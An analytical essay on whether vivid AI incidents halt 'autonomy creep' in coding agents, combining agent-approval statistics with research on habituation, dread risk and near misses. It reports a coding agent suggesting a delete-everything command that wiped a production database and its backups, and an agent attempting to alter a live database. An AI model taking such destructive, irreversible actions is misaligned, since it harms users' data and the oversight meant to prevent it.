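# Do salient incidents halt the gradual expansion of AI autonomy?

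## Why an incident might halt the gradual grant of autonomy to AI

Autonomy creep is the gradual expansion, in steps that each seem minor, of what AI systems may do without human approval. The term applies mainly to AI agents, which are systems built on language models that can run programs, edit files and otherwise act on a person's behalf. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator (the least autonomy) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer (the most). The paper treats the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a poor one run unattended. Autonomy creep moves users towards the observer role without anyone deciding on the overall change.

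One reply to worries about this drift is that it will correct itself. On this view, an AI system will eventually cause a salient incident, meaning something bad and vivid enough to get wide attention. People who had stopped watching will then start again and take back some of the autonomy they had handed over. This is plausible, but much has to go right after an incident for it to lead to a lasting limit.

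### How a user stops checking

Suppose a programmer installs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and runs it in manual mode, where it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. On the first afternoon she reads every request. Nearly all of them are for routine actions such as running the project's tests, so by the second week she clicks "don't ask again" for a few kinds of command. Then she writes a rule that lets the agent run any Python program, which amounts to general permission because a Python program can do almost anything on a computer. A month later she starts her sessions with the checks switched off. Through several small decisions to avoid routine requests, she has given the agent free access to her machine without ever deciding that it should have that access.

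Real users follow something like this path. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. The share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions, which Anthropic interpreted as a steady accumulation of trust. But part of the rise may be because the heaviest users were more willing to use automatic approval from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day.

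Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of the time the agent worked before stopping also rose, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic inferred that better models could not be the whole explanation and that users were also giving existing models more autonomy.

Users almost always approve coding agents' permission requests. Claude Code users accepted 93% of them according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, accepted 97.1% over a sample week, according to *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026). Every tool was already trusted at the start of 13.4% of Kiro sessions that week, and the corresponding share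 for Claude Code was 25%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, though. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user approves 97. Anthropic tested how people respond to the rare dangerous request. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and, partway through, swapped one ordinary request for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its product. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, which may have made them laxer than a programmer on a real project, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Still, the choice of testers does not easily explain such a large fall within one session.

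### Why repetition dulls concern

When permission requests keep turning out to be harmless, people come to expect that the next one will be too. Reading each request takes effort and almost never has a visible benefit. Psychologists call a weakening response to a repeated stimulus habituation, and security researchers call it approval fatigue when the stimulus is a request for permission. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved by default. One interviewee said that checking defeats the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

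In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) said that he, like many others, was running coding agents with almost unlimited access, and "every time I do it, my computer doesn't get wiped." This makes the practice feel fine. The feeling is partly reasonable, because a hundred safe runs are some evidence of safety, but they are poor evidence about the kind of event the checks exist for, one that happens once in ten thousand runs.

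Organisations that break their own safety rules without consequence can also come to treat the breach as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "normalization of deviance", and people have partly blamed it for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the phrase to AI in an essay that Willison (2025) took up. He argued that companies skip human oversight because nothing went wrong last time, and so mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

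Not every grant of autonomy is a mistake. Anthropic found that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, and took this as a sign that they had switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* accepts that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends relaxing the requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. Creep is a problem because the limits loosen whether or not anyone has checked the evidence of reliability.

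Anthropic looked at some evidence before it moved a limit for a great many people at once. On 14 August 2026, it made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in an experiment with paid testers, which is a strong argument for the change. The change also shifted the baseline, the level of AI autonomy that people treat as normal and judge the next step against. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation, describes auto mode as the built-in starting point, so a new user may never go through a stage of approving each action.

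### One lost database

On 26 February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses for data engineers, was using Claude Code to move a website. He managed his servers with Terraform, which creates or deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written description and records what exists in a "state" file. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says the agent advised him to keep the new project separate from the old one, and he overruled it. He was running the agent with permission checks off. When its plan listed about a hundred new resources instead of the five or six he expected, it was already creating them.

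Grigorev stopped it and began cleaning up. As he did, the agent unpacked his real state file into the working folder, so Terraform's records now described the live system. The agent then suggested deleting everything with a single command, and he agreed. This deleted the course database and its automatic backups, which Amazon's cloud service removes along with a database. Two and a half years of students' work was gone for about a day, until Amazon's support staff recovered a copy. Grigorev wrote in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he had been "overly reliant" on the agent.

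Switching off the checks contributed to the damage, but Grigorev also saw the destructive command and approved it on the agent's suggestion. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) suggests that people who keep the formal power to decide may often defer to the agent in this way. In a randomized trial, 50 professional analysts each worked on a statistical problem with a coding agent, and 86% of the time they chose the option the agent had been instructed to favour.

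Afterwards he turned on deletion protection, set up a nightly backup that does not depend on the database, and split the two projects. According to Tom's Hardware, he also stopped the agent from running Terraform commands and committed to reviewing each of its plans by hand. But he kept using the agent, and told Rootly that he didn't blame it and, given the time it saves, didn't "want to go back to the old way".

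### Six premises

The claim that incidents halt autonomy creep implies that a society will react to a vivid loss as Grigorev did, by recognizing the danger and tightening control. In 2025 Willison raised the underlying worry by asking whether anyone would care about a certain class of attack on AI systems until it did headline-grabbing economic harm. In January 2026 Willison predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within the year, but admitted having made much the same prediction every six months without it coming true. Some writers on AI risk use "warning shot" to mean an incident short of catastrophe that could prompt action against a larger one. Six things have to be true for a warning shot to have that effect.

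1. People notice the incident. Grigorev published his own account, the press picked it up, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, logged it in its incident monitor. Many failures never get that far. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, including an attempt to alter a live database, and outsiders know of these cases because the company chose to describe them.

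2. They hold it against the AI's autonomy. Other culprits are usually available. Grigorev blamed his own process, and a reader could as easily blame the rule that deletes backups with the database. The monitor's entry, the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), cites overreliance and insufficient safeguards, which points at autonomy only in part.

3. The alarm spreads to other grants of autonomy. A user who stops an agent from touching servers may go on letting it read email. If every incident makes people careful only about the exact thing that went wrong, the total keeps growing around a few fenced-off spots.

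4. The alarm becomes limits, which may be laws, changes to products or new habits among users. Feeling worried is cheap, and a worried user with a deadline still has to decide whether to read the next request.

5. The limits outlast the alarm. They differ a great deal in this respect. Deletion protection stays on until somebody turns it off, whereas a resolution to read every plan needs renewing each day, under exactly the conditions that wore the attention down before.

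6. All this happens while people can still withdraw the autonomy. An agent that a company tried out last week is easy to remove. One that does a large part of its work is not.

The difficulty of taking work back from AI gets less attention than it deserves. Anthropic puts the average use of Claude Code at 20 hours per user per week. Campbell (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI erodes the skills needed to oversee it, so the people who would take the work back may be less able to do it. Sometimes a withdrawal fails for a technical reason. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how Microsoft's assistant Copilot kept returning stored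 content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them.

The argument requires all six premises to hold, so its conclusion can be unlikely even if each premise is likely. If each premise had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all six would hold about one time in four (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26). The 80% is only illustrative, and a run of incidents would give many chances for all six to hold.

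### Absorption, spike and step

An incident that people notice can have one of three outcomes. In absorption, people treat it as an ordinary drawback of a useful tool, and nothing lasting changes. In a spike, people react, for example when users turn checks back on or a company suspends a feature, but autonomy later returns to its old level. In a step, part of the change lasts. Comparing only the month before the incident with a year later doesn't show whether there was absorption or a spike, because autonomy is back at its old level in both cases.

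A one-time drop in autonomy need not halt its expansion either, because the underlying trend is upward. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a request for approval, and Anthropic estimated that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Suppose an incident frightened ten percent of all users into temporarily deleting their rules. If growth then resumed at the same pace, the share would recover in about ten weeks. To halt the expansion, an incident has to change the rate of growth as well as the level. A reset, meaning a lasting shift towards caution in what people accept, is therefore a stronger result than a visible drop in the weeks after a scare.

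It also matters whether an incident changes attitudes (what people say and feel about AI autonomy), political attention (the time legislators and officials give it), rules (laws, company policies and product restrictions) or use (what people let the systems do). These can move separately, and attitudes and use already do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who work with coding agents. Between 62% and 68% were very or extremely concerned about each of several dangers, such as unsafe commands or leaked secrets, yet 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

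The survey bears directly on the fourth premise. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They did not ask about behaviour before and after a particular event, and the survey cannot establish that knowing about incidents makes anyone careless. But the results do not support the idea that hearing of trouble is enough to make developers check more. Greater concern was associated with some privacy habits, such as removing sensitive details before giving the agent a task, but not with the use of safeguards in any of the 80 combinations tested.

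A single rule change can both expand and limit an AI's autonomy. Less than six months after Grigorev lost his database, Anthropic introduced a new default that let agents take most actions without a human approving each one, but added a classifier designed to block destructive and irreversible actions. The company's announcement does not connect the change to his case.

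## Habituation, dishabituation and sensitization in the laboratory

A programmer who has stopped reading permission requests has habituated to them. If an incident made her read them again, that would be dishabituation, the return of a response that repetition had weakened. Both terms come from experiments on reflexes, where they have narrower meanings than in arguments about public alarm. The same experiments also revealed sensitization, a general increase in responsiveness that is easy to confuse with dishabituation but has different consequences after an AI incident.

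### A tone, a shock and the tone again

Suppose a rat hears the same loud tone every half minute. It jumps at the first, flinches at the tenth and hardly moves at the thirtieth. This weakening counts as habituation only if nothing simpler explains it, such as tired muscles or dulled ears. An experimenter can test for tired muscles by playing a different sound and seeing whether the rat jumps at full strength. As for the ears, Davis and Egger report in the encyclopedia article *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* that a familiar sound still produces the same electrical activity as before in the early stages of the auditory system, so the change must lie deeper in the nervous system.

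Next the rat gets a brief shock to its feet, and then the old tone plays again. If the rat jumps higher than it did at the thirtieth tone, the difference is dishabituation. A jump at the shock itself or at a new sound doesn't count. Researchers often get this wrong, according to *Auditory Stimulation Dishabituates Olfactory Responses via Noradrenergic Cortical Modulation* (2009). In an example from Florida State University lecture slides, a taster stops reacting to lemon and is then given lime. A reaction to the lime shows only that she can tell the two apart. The test for dishabituation is how she reacts to the next lemon.

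Sensitization is a general rise in responsiveness after a strong stimulus, so an experimenter looks for it in responses that never habituated. She might flash an unfamiliar light and compare the shocked rat's reaction with that of rats that had no shock. She could also leave out the long series of tones. *Mice Lacking Serotonin 2C Receptors Have increased Affective Responses to Aversive Stimuli* (2015) reports that mice startled harder at a noise after a mild foot shock, given without warning, than before it. Stronger shocks increase the startle more, according to the review *Modulation of physiological reflexes by pain*.

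The same distinction applies when the programmer hears that a coding agent has deleted a company's records. If she goes back to reading the requests she had been approving without reading, that is dishabituation. If she also becomes wary of an email assistant she installed yesterday, that is sensitization, because she had no time to get used to the assistant.

### What wears off and what comes back

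The standard list of habituation's properties goes back to a 1966 review by Thompson and Spencer. In August 2007, researchers who worked on many different species met to revise it. Rankin and colleagues (2009) published the revised list in *Habituation revisited*, with few changes and one new item, on habituation that lasts for hours, days or weeks. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019) observe in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* that researchers have long agreed on these facts but still disagree about how to explain them.

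Responses to weak stimuli habituate fastest, and very intense stimuli may produce no visible habituation at all. Davis and Egger describe a 1968 experiment that complicates this pattern. Animals heard either strong or weak tones, and then all heard the same test tone. Those previously exposed to strong tones had lost more of their response. A strong stimulus can apparently keep provoking a reaction while the animal is learning to ignore it.

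A habituated response recovers at least partly with rest. But after several rounds of repetition and rest, the response declines more quickly, and repeating the stimulus after the response has reached its lowest level can still delay recovery. Frequent repetition reduces a response faster, but in a 1970 study that Davis and Egger describe, widely spaced repetition left the larger decrease when all the animals faced the same test.

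In the 1966 list, dishabituation requires another stimulus, "usually strong". The 2009 list requires only a different stimulus, so strength is not part of the definition, though it can still determine the result. Hermit crabs withdraw into their shells at the sight of a predator, but gradually stop if no harm follows. Stahlman and colleagues (2011) found that a 10-second noise at 89 decibels did not significantly restore this response, but a 50-second noise at 95 decibels did. Because the second noise was both longer and louder, the experiment can't show which change made the difference.

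Dishabituating stimuli also become less effective with repetition. If the experimenter shocks the rat before every thirtieth tone, each shock restores less of the rat's original jump than the one before it.

### Two processes added together

Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, explained most of this with two processes: habituation, which weakens the response, and sensitization, which strengthens it. The two develop independently and combine to produce the observed behaviour. *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* (Poon and Young, 2006) explains that the theory places habituation in the particular pathway that leads from the tone to the jump, and sensitization in a separate "state system" that sets how excited or ready to respond the whole animal is.

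On this theory, each stimulus drives both processes. A quiet tone adds a little habituation every time and almost no sensitization. A shock adds a lot of sensitization, which then fades whether or not the tone continues. The response at any moment equals the starting response, minus accumulated habituation, plus remaining sensitization. In the invented numbers below, the starting response is 100.

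| Moment | Taken off by habituation | Put on by sensitization | Response to the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tone | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Second tone | 15 | 25 | 110 |
| Thirtieth tone | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Tone just after a shock | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Tone ten minutes later, the series still running | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Tone just after another shock | 70 | 20 | 50 |

The response can rise before it falls, as it does at the second tone, because a startling sound may arouse the animal faster than the animal gets used to it. After the shock the response rises from 30 to 70, although habituation still subtracts the full 70. The shock has only masked the habituation, and ten minutes later the response is back to its level before the shock. Another shock adds less because the rat is getting used to shocks.

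The same arithmetic applies to a stimulus the rat never habituated to. A light that drew a response of 40 before the shock would draw 80 just after it. The arithmetic could also explain the puzzle of strong stimuli. According to Florida State University's slides, an intense stimulus may cause as much habituation as a weak one, but also extra sensitization that hides it. That fits the later test, which showed that the animals had learned more from the strong tones.

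So for Groves and Thompson dishabituation is nothing more than sensitization that happens to show up in a habituated response.

### A model of what to expect

The Soviet psychologist Evgeny Sokolov had offered a different explanation, in which the brain builds a model of the stimuli it receives and compares each new one with it. A stimulus that doesn't fit the model sets off an orienting response, which turns the animal's attention to whatever has changed. One that fits gets little response, because higher brain centres hold the reaction back. A surprising event disturbs this process, so the animal reacts afresh to the familiar tone that comes next, until the match is good again. Arousal amplifies whatever response the mismatch produces. The core idea is still current. *A formal analysis of the standard operating processes (SOP)* (Jorquera, Farfán and colleagues, 2024) compares two newer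 theories that both treat habituation as a shrinking gap between actual and remembered stimulation.

The two accounts lead to different predictions about individuals. If dishabituation is only added arousal, the people whom an odd event arouses most should also show the largest recovery in their response to the familiar one. *The mechanism of dishabituation* (Steiner and Barry, 2014) tested this on 24 students. Each heard ten identical quiet tones through headphones, then one tone of a different pitch, then the original tone two to four times more, with 13 to 15 seconds between tones. Electrodes on two fingers measured how well the skin conducted electricity. A brief jump after a tone counted as a response to it, and the slower-moving level just before a tone counted as general arousal. Each student did this twice, once with no task and once while silently counting the tones.

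The response to the original tone was larger after the odd tone than just before it (dishabituation), and arousal also rose (sensitization). Across students, the sizes of the two effects were only weakly correlated, at 0.21 with no task and 0.17 with counting, and neither correlation was reliably different from zero. Steiner and Barry concluded that dishabituation is an interruption of habituation, as Sokolov had proposed, and is separate from the rise in arousal. Their earlier paper, *Exploring the mechanism of dishabituation* (2011), had shown this only for tones that the students had no reason to care about, because its gaps of five to seven seconds were too short for the response to the odd tone to die away when students were counting.

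The result only weakly supports the conclusion. With 24 people, a measured correlation of 0.21 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.2 to almost 0.6, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between arousal and dishabituation. The odd tone was also mild, a change of pitch at the same volume. Groves and Thompson built their theory partly on strong stimuli, and it may still be right about shocks. Arousal was clearly relevant to responding in general, since over the whole series students responded more to a tone when their arousal just before it was higher, with correlations of about 0.4.

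Work on smell gives Sokolov's side some independent support. In *Auditory Stimulation Dishabituates Olfactory Responses via Noradrenergic Cortical Modulation*, a sound restored a habituated response to an odour. Blocking receptors for noradrenaline, a chemical messenger linked to alertness, in one smell-processing region of the brain disrupted this recovery. The researchers took this to suggest that the sound reverses the brain changes underlying habituation. They also cite findings in the sea slug *Aplysia* that both mechanisms may operate. For now, the safest reading is probably that both do, with general arousal contributing more after a shock and a broken expectation more after a surprise.

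### What the theories imply for a public or a regulator

In this analogy, the stream of tones represents routine permission requests and minor AI faults, and the shock represents a salient incident. If Groves and Thompson are right, an incident alarms people without undoing their habit of inattention. The alarm is general, so it could extend to uses of AI that had nothing to do with the incident. The argument that incidents halt the expansion of AI autonomy depends on alarm spreading in this way, but this kind of alarm also fades on its own. The result would be a temporary rise in alarm, unless somebody used it to set a limit while it lasted.

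On Sokolov's account, the reaction depends on how far an event departs from what people expect. A small incident of a new kind could then get more attention than a large one of a familiar kind. By the tenth time a coding agent deleted a database, most people would expect this to happen sometimes. The strength of the reaction would also depend on how alert people already were, so the same surprising failure should provoke a stronger reaction when people are nervous than when they are calm.

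On either account, each incident in a series should have less effect than the last. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a computer simulation of a third theory, by the psychologist Allan Wagner, in which an animal comes to expect a stimulus in the setting where it usually occurs. They presented a distracting stimulus in each of three simulated sessions, and it restored less of the habituated response each time, partly because the simulated animal had come to expect it in that setting. A regulator who receives an incident report every month would likewise come to expect one.

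Very intense stimuli are an exception. *Repeated elicitation of the acoustic startle reflex leads to sensitisation* (2011) reports that repeated sounds intense enough to startle caused fear and avoidance. A run of very bad incidents might therefore alarm the public more each time. People should quickly stop noticing small faults. If the 1968 result holds for people, those who had lived through several large incidents would react less to a medium-sized one than those who had seen only small ones.

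Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that an animal habituated to a stimulus in one place can respond to it again in another. *Environmental Context Modulates Habituation of Visually Evoked Defensive Behavior* (2026) notes that Wagner's theory explicitly predicts this and dual-process theory does not. A programmer who approves everything in her coding tool might then read the same request with care in an unfamiliar program, even without an incident to prompt her. This would help designers of approval screens, though the effect should wear off as the new program becomes familiar.

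In Steiner and Barry's counting task, students responded more strongly to tones they had to count, and those responses declined less steadily over the ten repetitions. This suggests that a paid reviewer or a safety inspector, for whom each report is a task, may stay responsive for longer than a user who finds the same report an interruption. Counting kept the response at a higher level but didn't prevent habituation.

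### Where the analogy fails

In the rat's case, the shock is unrelated to the tone. An agent that deletes a database, by contrast, does the harm that the permission request was meant to prevent, which could make the effect of an incident last longer than the reflex experiments imply. When something painful follows a sound that an animal had learned to ignore, the animal responds to the sound more strongly than it did at the start, according to EBSCO's *Animal habituation and sensitization*. The animal has learned that one event predicts another, which psychologists call conditioning. Davis and Egger write that theories of enduring habituation or sensitization inevitably appeal to conditioning.

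A programmer who lost her data because of an action she approved is in this position. One who only reads about someone else's loss is closer to the rat that got an unrelated shock. Even a victim may not blame the agent, and Grigorev did not.

A rat gains nothing by ignoring a tone, but a programmer who approves a request is rewarded by being able to get on with her work. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, contrast habituation, in which repetition weakens a response, with reinforcement, in which a rewarding consequence strengthens the behaviour that produces it. Permission requests probably do both, reducing users' attention while reinforcing the habit of approving. An incident may restore attention, but it leaves the reward for approving unchanged. This reward, which dual-process theory leaves out, is a reason to expect users' caution to fade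 faster than their worry.

Much of the public has no habituated response to permission requests, because people who have never used an agent have never seen one. They hear about a deleted database only as news, and any alarm they feel would be a first reaction or sensitization rather than dishabituation. Newcomers to Claude Code are also unhabituated, but those who start in auto mode see few requests to become alert to.

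We also can't use reflex experiments to work out how long a public reaction should last. Steiner and Barry measured changes over seconds, and some habituation lasts for weeks, but there is no rule for converting either figure into months of newspaper coverage or years of legislation. We may learn something about attention from sweating fingers, but very little about whether a company will change a product.

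The largest difference is that a society can store its reaction outside anyone's nervous system, which a reflex cannot do. A law, like Grigorev's deletion protection, keeps working when nobody is thinking about the accident behind it. A legislature that acts during a brief alarm can therefore make a lasting change, and how alarmed its members feel a year later matters much less. Companies that sell agents also gain when alarm subsides, while victims and campaigners have reasons to keep it going, so the rate at which concern fades depends partly on these competing interests, whereas in a rat it depends only on physiology.

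Some predictions remain as hypotheses, mostly about attention. One is that users will check more carefully after an incident and then drift back, unless a rule or a product change keeps them checking. Companies could test this from their own records by tracking the weekly share of sessions with automatic approval before and after a widely reported failure. Similar incidents in a row should draw smaller reactions, unless one is far more severe or new in kind. Alarm that spreads to unrelated uses of AI should fade sooner than distrust of the particular thing that failed, because general arousal fades while a learned connection between an action and a loss can persist. For regulators, these predictions apply only to how much attention they give a problem, not to the rules they have already made.

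Recovery of a response with rest is the item on Rankin's list that applies least well to AI oversight. A rat that has heard no tones for an hour startles again because its habituation has partly worn off, but a regulator who hears of no incidents for a year has some evidence, reliable or not, that the systems are safe, and may well let them do more.

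## How accidents and near misses change people's judgement and behaviour

People who hear of an accident estimate how likely another one is, and that estimate affects what they do next. One vivid event can push the estimate far too high, and psychologists have two main explanations for this, availability and dread. A near miss, however, often lowers the estimate.

### Availability and dread

Few people know how often coding agents delete databases. Someone asked to guess would probably try to remember cases, and if one came to mind quickly, would conclude that it happens fairly often. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) called this shortcut of judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind the availability heuristic. In one demonstration, they asked people whether certain letters, such as K, appear more often as the first or the third letter of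 English words. Most people chose the first. All the letters tested are actually more common in third place, but it is much easier to think of words that start with K than of words with K as the third letter.

Judging risk by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because common things tend to be easy to recall. It goes wrong when an example is memorable for some reason other than frequency, such as heavy news coverage. An incident can then raise people's estimate of a risk that hasn't changed, and the estimate should fall again as the memory fades. The same shortcut can also make people less cautious, because a programmer may recall her own safe sessions with an agent more easily than one disaster she read about.

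Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, defines a dread risk as an unlikely event that kills many people at once, and says that people tend to avoid such risks. They don't react this way to deaths spread over a longer period. For example, preventable medical errors killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, yet few people would avoid hospitals even after learning this.

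Gigerenzer considers three reasons for the difference. First, early humans lived in small bands that might not have survived losing many members at once, so evolution may have prepared people to learn this kind of fear from a single event. Second, few people know that driving 12 miles is about as deadly as a nonstop flight. Third, people feel in control when they drive. He thinks each reason has some truth but none is enough alone. Car passengers, for instance, have little control but typically feel little fear. The psychologist Paul Slovic, quoted in Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, suggested that people may estimate risk from their emotional reactions, a shortcut that often serves them well.

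If dread works this way, many small failures by AI agents, such as lost files and leaked passwords, would cause little of it, however large the total damage, while one failure that killed a hundred people in an afternoon would cause a great deal. Feeling in control may also reduce dread, and a user who clicks "approve" may feel in control even if she hasn't read the request.

### Driving instead of flying

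The best-known example of dread leading to harm is Americans' travel after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Gigerenzer hypothesised that people avoided planes, that some of them drove instead, and that some of those drivers died in crashes. The first part is easy to confirm, since airline passenger miles were 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17% lower in November and 12% lower in December.

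Nobody recorded how many people drove because they were afraid to fly, so he looked for indirect evidence in official road statistics. If travellers had switched from planes to cars, driving should have risen suddenly after the attacks, most of all on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic. The figures below show the change in miles driven from the same months a year earlier.

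| Period | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 (before the attacks) | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

To estimate the extra road deaths after the September 11 attacks, Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal crashes in each calendar month from 1996 to 2000 and added nine, because the first eight months of 2001 had run slightly above that average. Fatal crashes exceeded this baseline in all twelve months from October 2001, by a total of 1,505. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is about 1,595 extra deaths, six times the 256 people who died aboard the four hijacked planes. The excess averaged roughly 125 crashes a month, compared with a usual monthly total of 2,500 to 3,500. An excess of that size in a single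 month would be weak evidence of a real increase, but chance is an unlikely explanation for twelve in a row.

Gigerenzer acknowledges that the cause is less certain than the count, because a study without an experiment cannot rule out every other explanation. Some people may have driven because new security checks made flying slower, rather than out of dread. His earlier analysis, which covered only the first three months, also drew a published reply, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals. National totals show less flying and more driving, but they can't show that the people who flew less were the ones who drove more.

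Gigerenzer also concluded that road traffic returned to normal after a year, but his figures don't establish this. Each figure compares a period with the same period a year earlier, so from October 2002 the comparison is with months after the September 11 attacks, when traffic was already high. If Americans had returned to their old habits, driving should have dropped clearly below the previous year's level. Instead, it rose slightly on all roads and barely fell on rural interstates. A lasting increase in driving would produce much the same figures, with a year of fast growth followed by ordinary growth from a higher level.

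Fatal crashes did return to their old level, which is clear because Gigerenzer measured them against a fixed baseline. The rise in deaths was therefore temporary, while part of the rise in driving may have lasted. If so, the added miles cannot fully explain the deaths, and people may also have driven worse under stress.

In March 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spaniards took fewer trains afterwards, but the drop was smaller than the American drop in flying after September 11 and lasted only two months. Road traffic and fatal crashes also fell, whereas in the United States they had risen. Gigerenzer suggests that Spain differed because it had less of a car culture and better public transport, and because decades of terrorism had made one more attack "more of a calculated risk". The explanation based on past terrorism resembles the laboratory finding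 that a strong stimulus has less effect when it is repeated. However, a comparison of two countries can't separate the influence of past terrorism from that of car culture or public transport.

The strong American reaction spread to flights that had no connection with the hijackers, as sensitization would, but it did not make people warier of roads. Whether an alarm makes people safer therefore depends on what they do instead. A company that removes an AI agent after a scare still has the agent's work to do. If tired staff take over that work, or the company switches to a less tested agent from another supplier, the risk could rise.

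### The same people before and after Fukushima

A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly, so it can follow individuals, which national statistics can't. *Acceptance of nuclear power* (Siegrist and Visschers, 2013) reports on 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland who filled in postal surveys in autumn 2010, in March 2011 immediately after the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, and again in October 2011. Because the first survey predated the accident, the study did not rely on people's memories of their earlier views.

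Average acceptance of nuclear power fell only moderately after the accident, and people's answers in one survey correlated highly with their answers in the others. For the most part, those who had accepted nuclear power most before the accident still accepted it most afterwards. Their earlier attitudes also strongly influenced how they rated future energy plans with different shares of nuclear power. Siegrist and Visschers concluded that people interpret an accident in light of what they already believe.

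The panel covers only the first half-year, and people who answer three postal surveys may have firmer opinions than those who drop out. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* reports that Swiss news coverage continued to focus on the drawbacks of nuclear energy, while coverage of the benefits returned to about its pre-accident level. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, report that falling acceptance was more strongly linked to a drop in perceived benefits than to a rise in perceived risk. Dread of nuclear power was already common before 2011, but many people reluctantly accepted it as a useful source of energy. After the accident, German politicians and an official ethics committee promised that the country could quickly replace nuclear power with clean and affordable alternatives. People then saw no point in keeping the riskier source.

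On this evidence, one deleted database would probably not turn many enthusiasts for AI agents into opponents. Enthusiasts would tend to blame a careless user, and sceptics would see what they had expected. Opinion would probably shift more when people believe they can get the same benefit more safely. Without such an alternative, they may do as Grigorev did and keep using the agent because it saves time.

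### Near misses that reassure

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested how people judge such events. Participants read about a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, and then rated the manager. They rated the manager similarly after a near miss and a success, but significantly differently after a failure. Participants included NASA employees and contractors as well as students, so professional experience with space missions did not remove the pattern.

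In further studies, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether these participants had simply lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, since surviving a near miss is some evidence that a system can withstand one. They concluded that the danger felt smaller to participants, who could therefore accept more risk without lowering that estimate.

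What people should conclude from a near miss depends on how they record it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard is equally likely to be sound or weak. A sound one gives a clean result 99% of the time, a near miss 1% of the time, and never fails. A weak one gives a clean result 80% of the time, a near miss 15% and a failure 5%. If an observer sees a near miss and records only "no harm done", her confidence that the safeguard is sound rises slightly, from 50% to 51%. If she records "near miss", her confidence should fall to about 6%, because weak safeguards produce near misses fifteen times as often as sound ones.

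*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) examined how members of the public and professional risk experts made decisions about a coming flood or storm. According to a Newswise release on the study, people who had escaped an earlier disaster by chance were less willing to evacuate, and the experts made the same mistake. People who had escaped by chance also chose less flood insurance.

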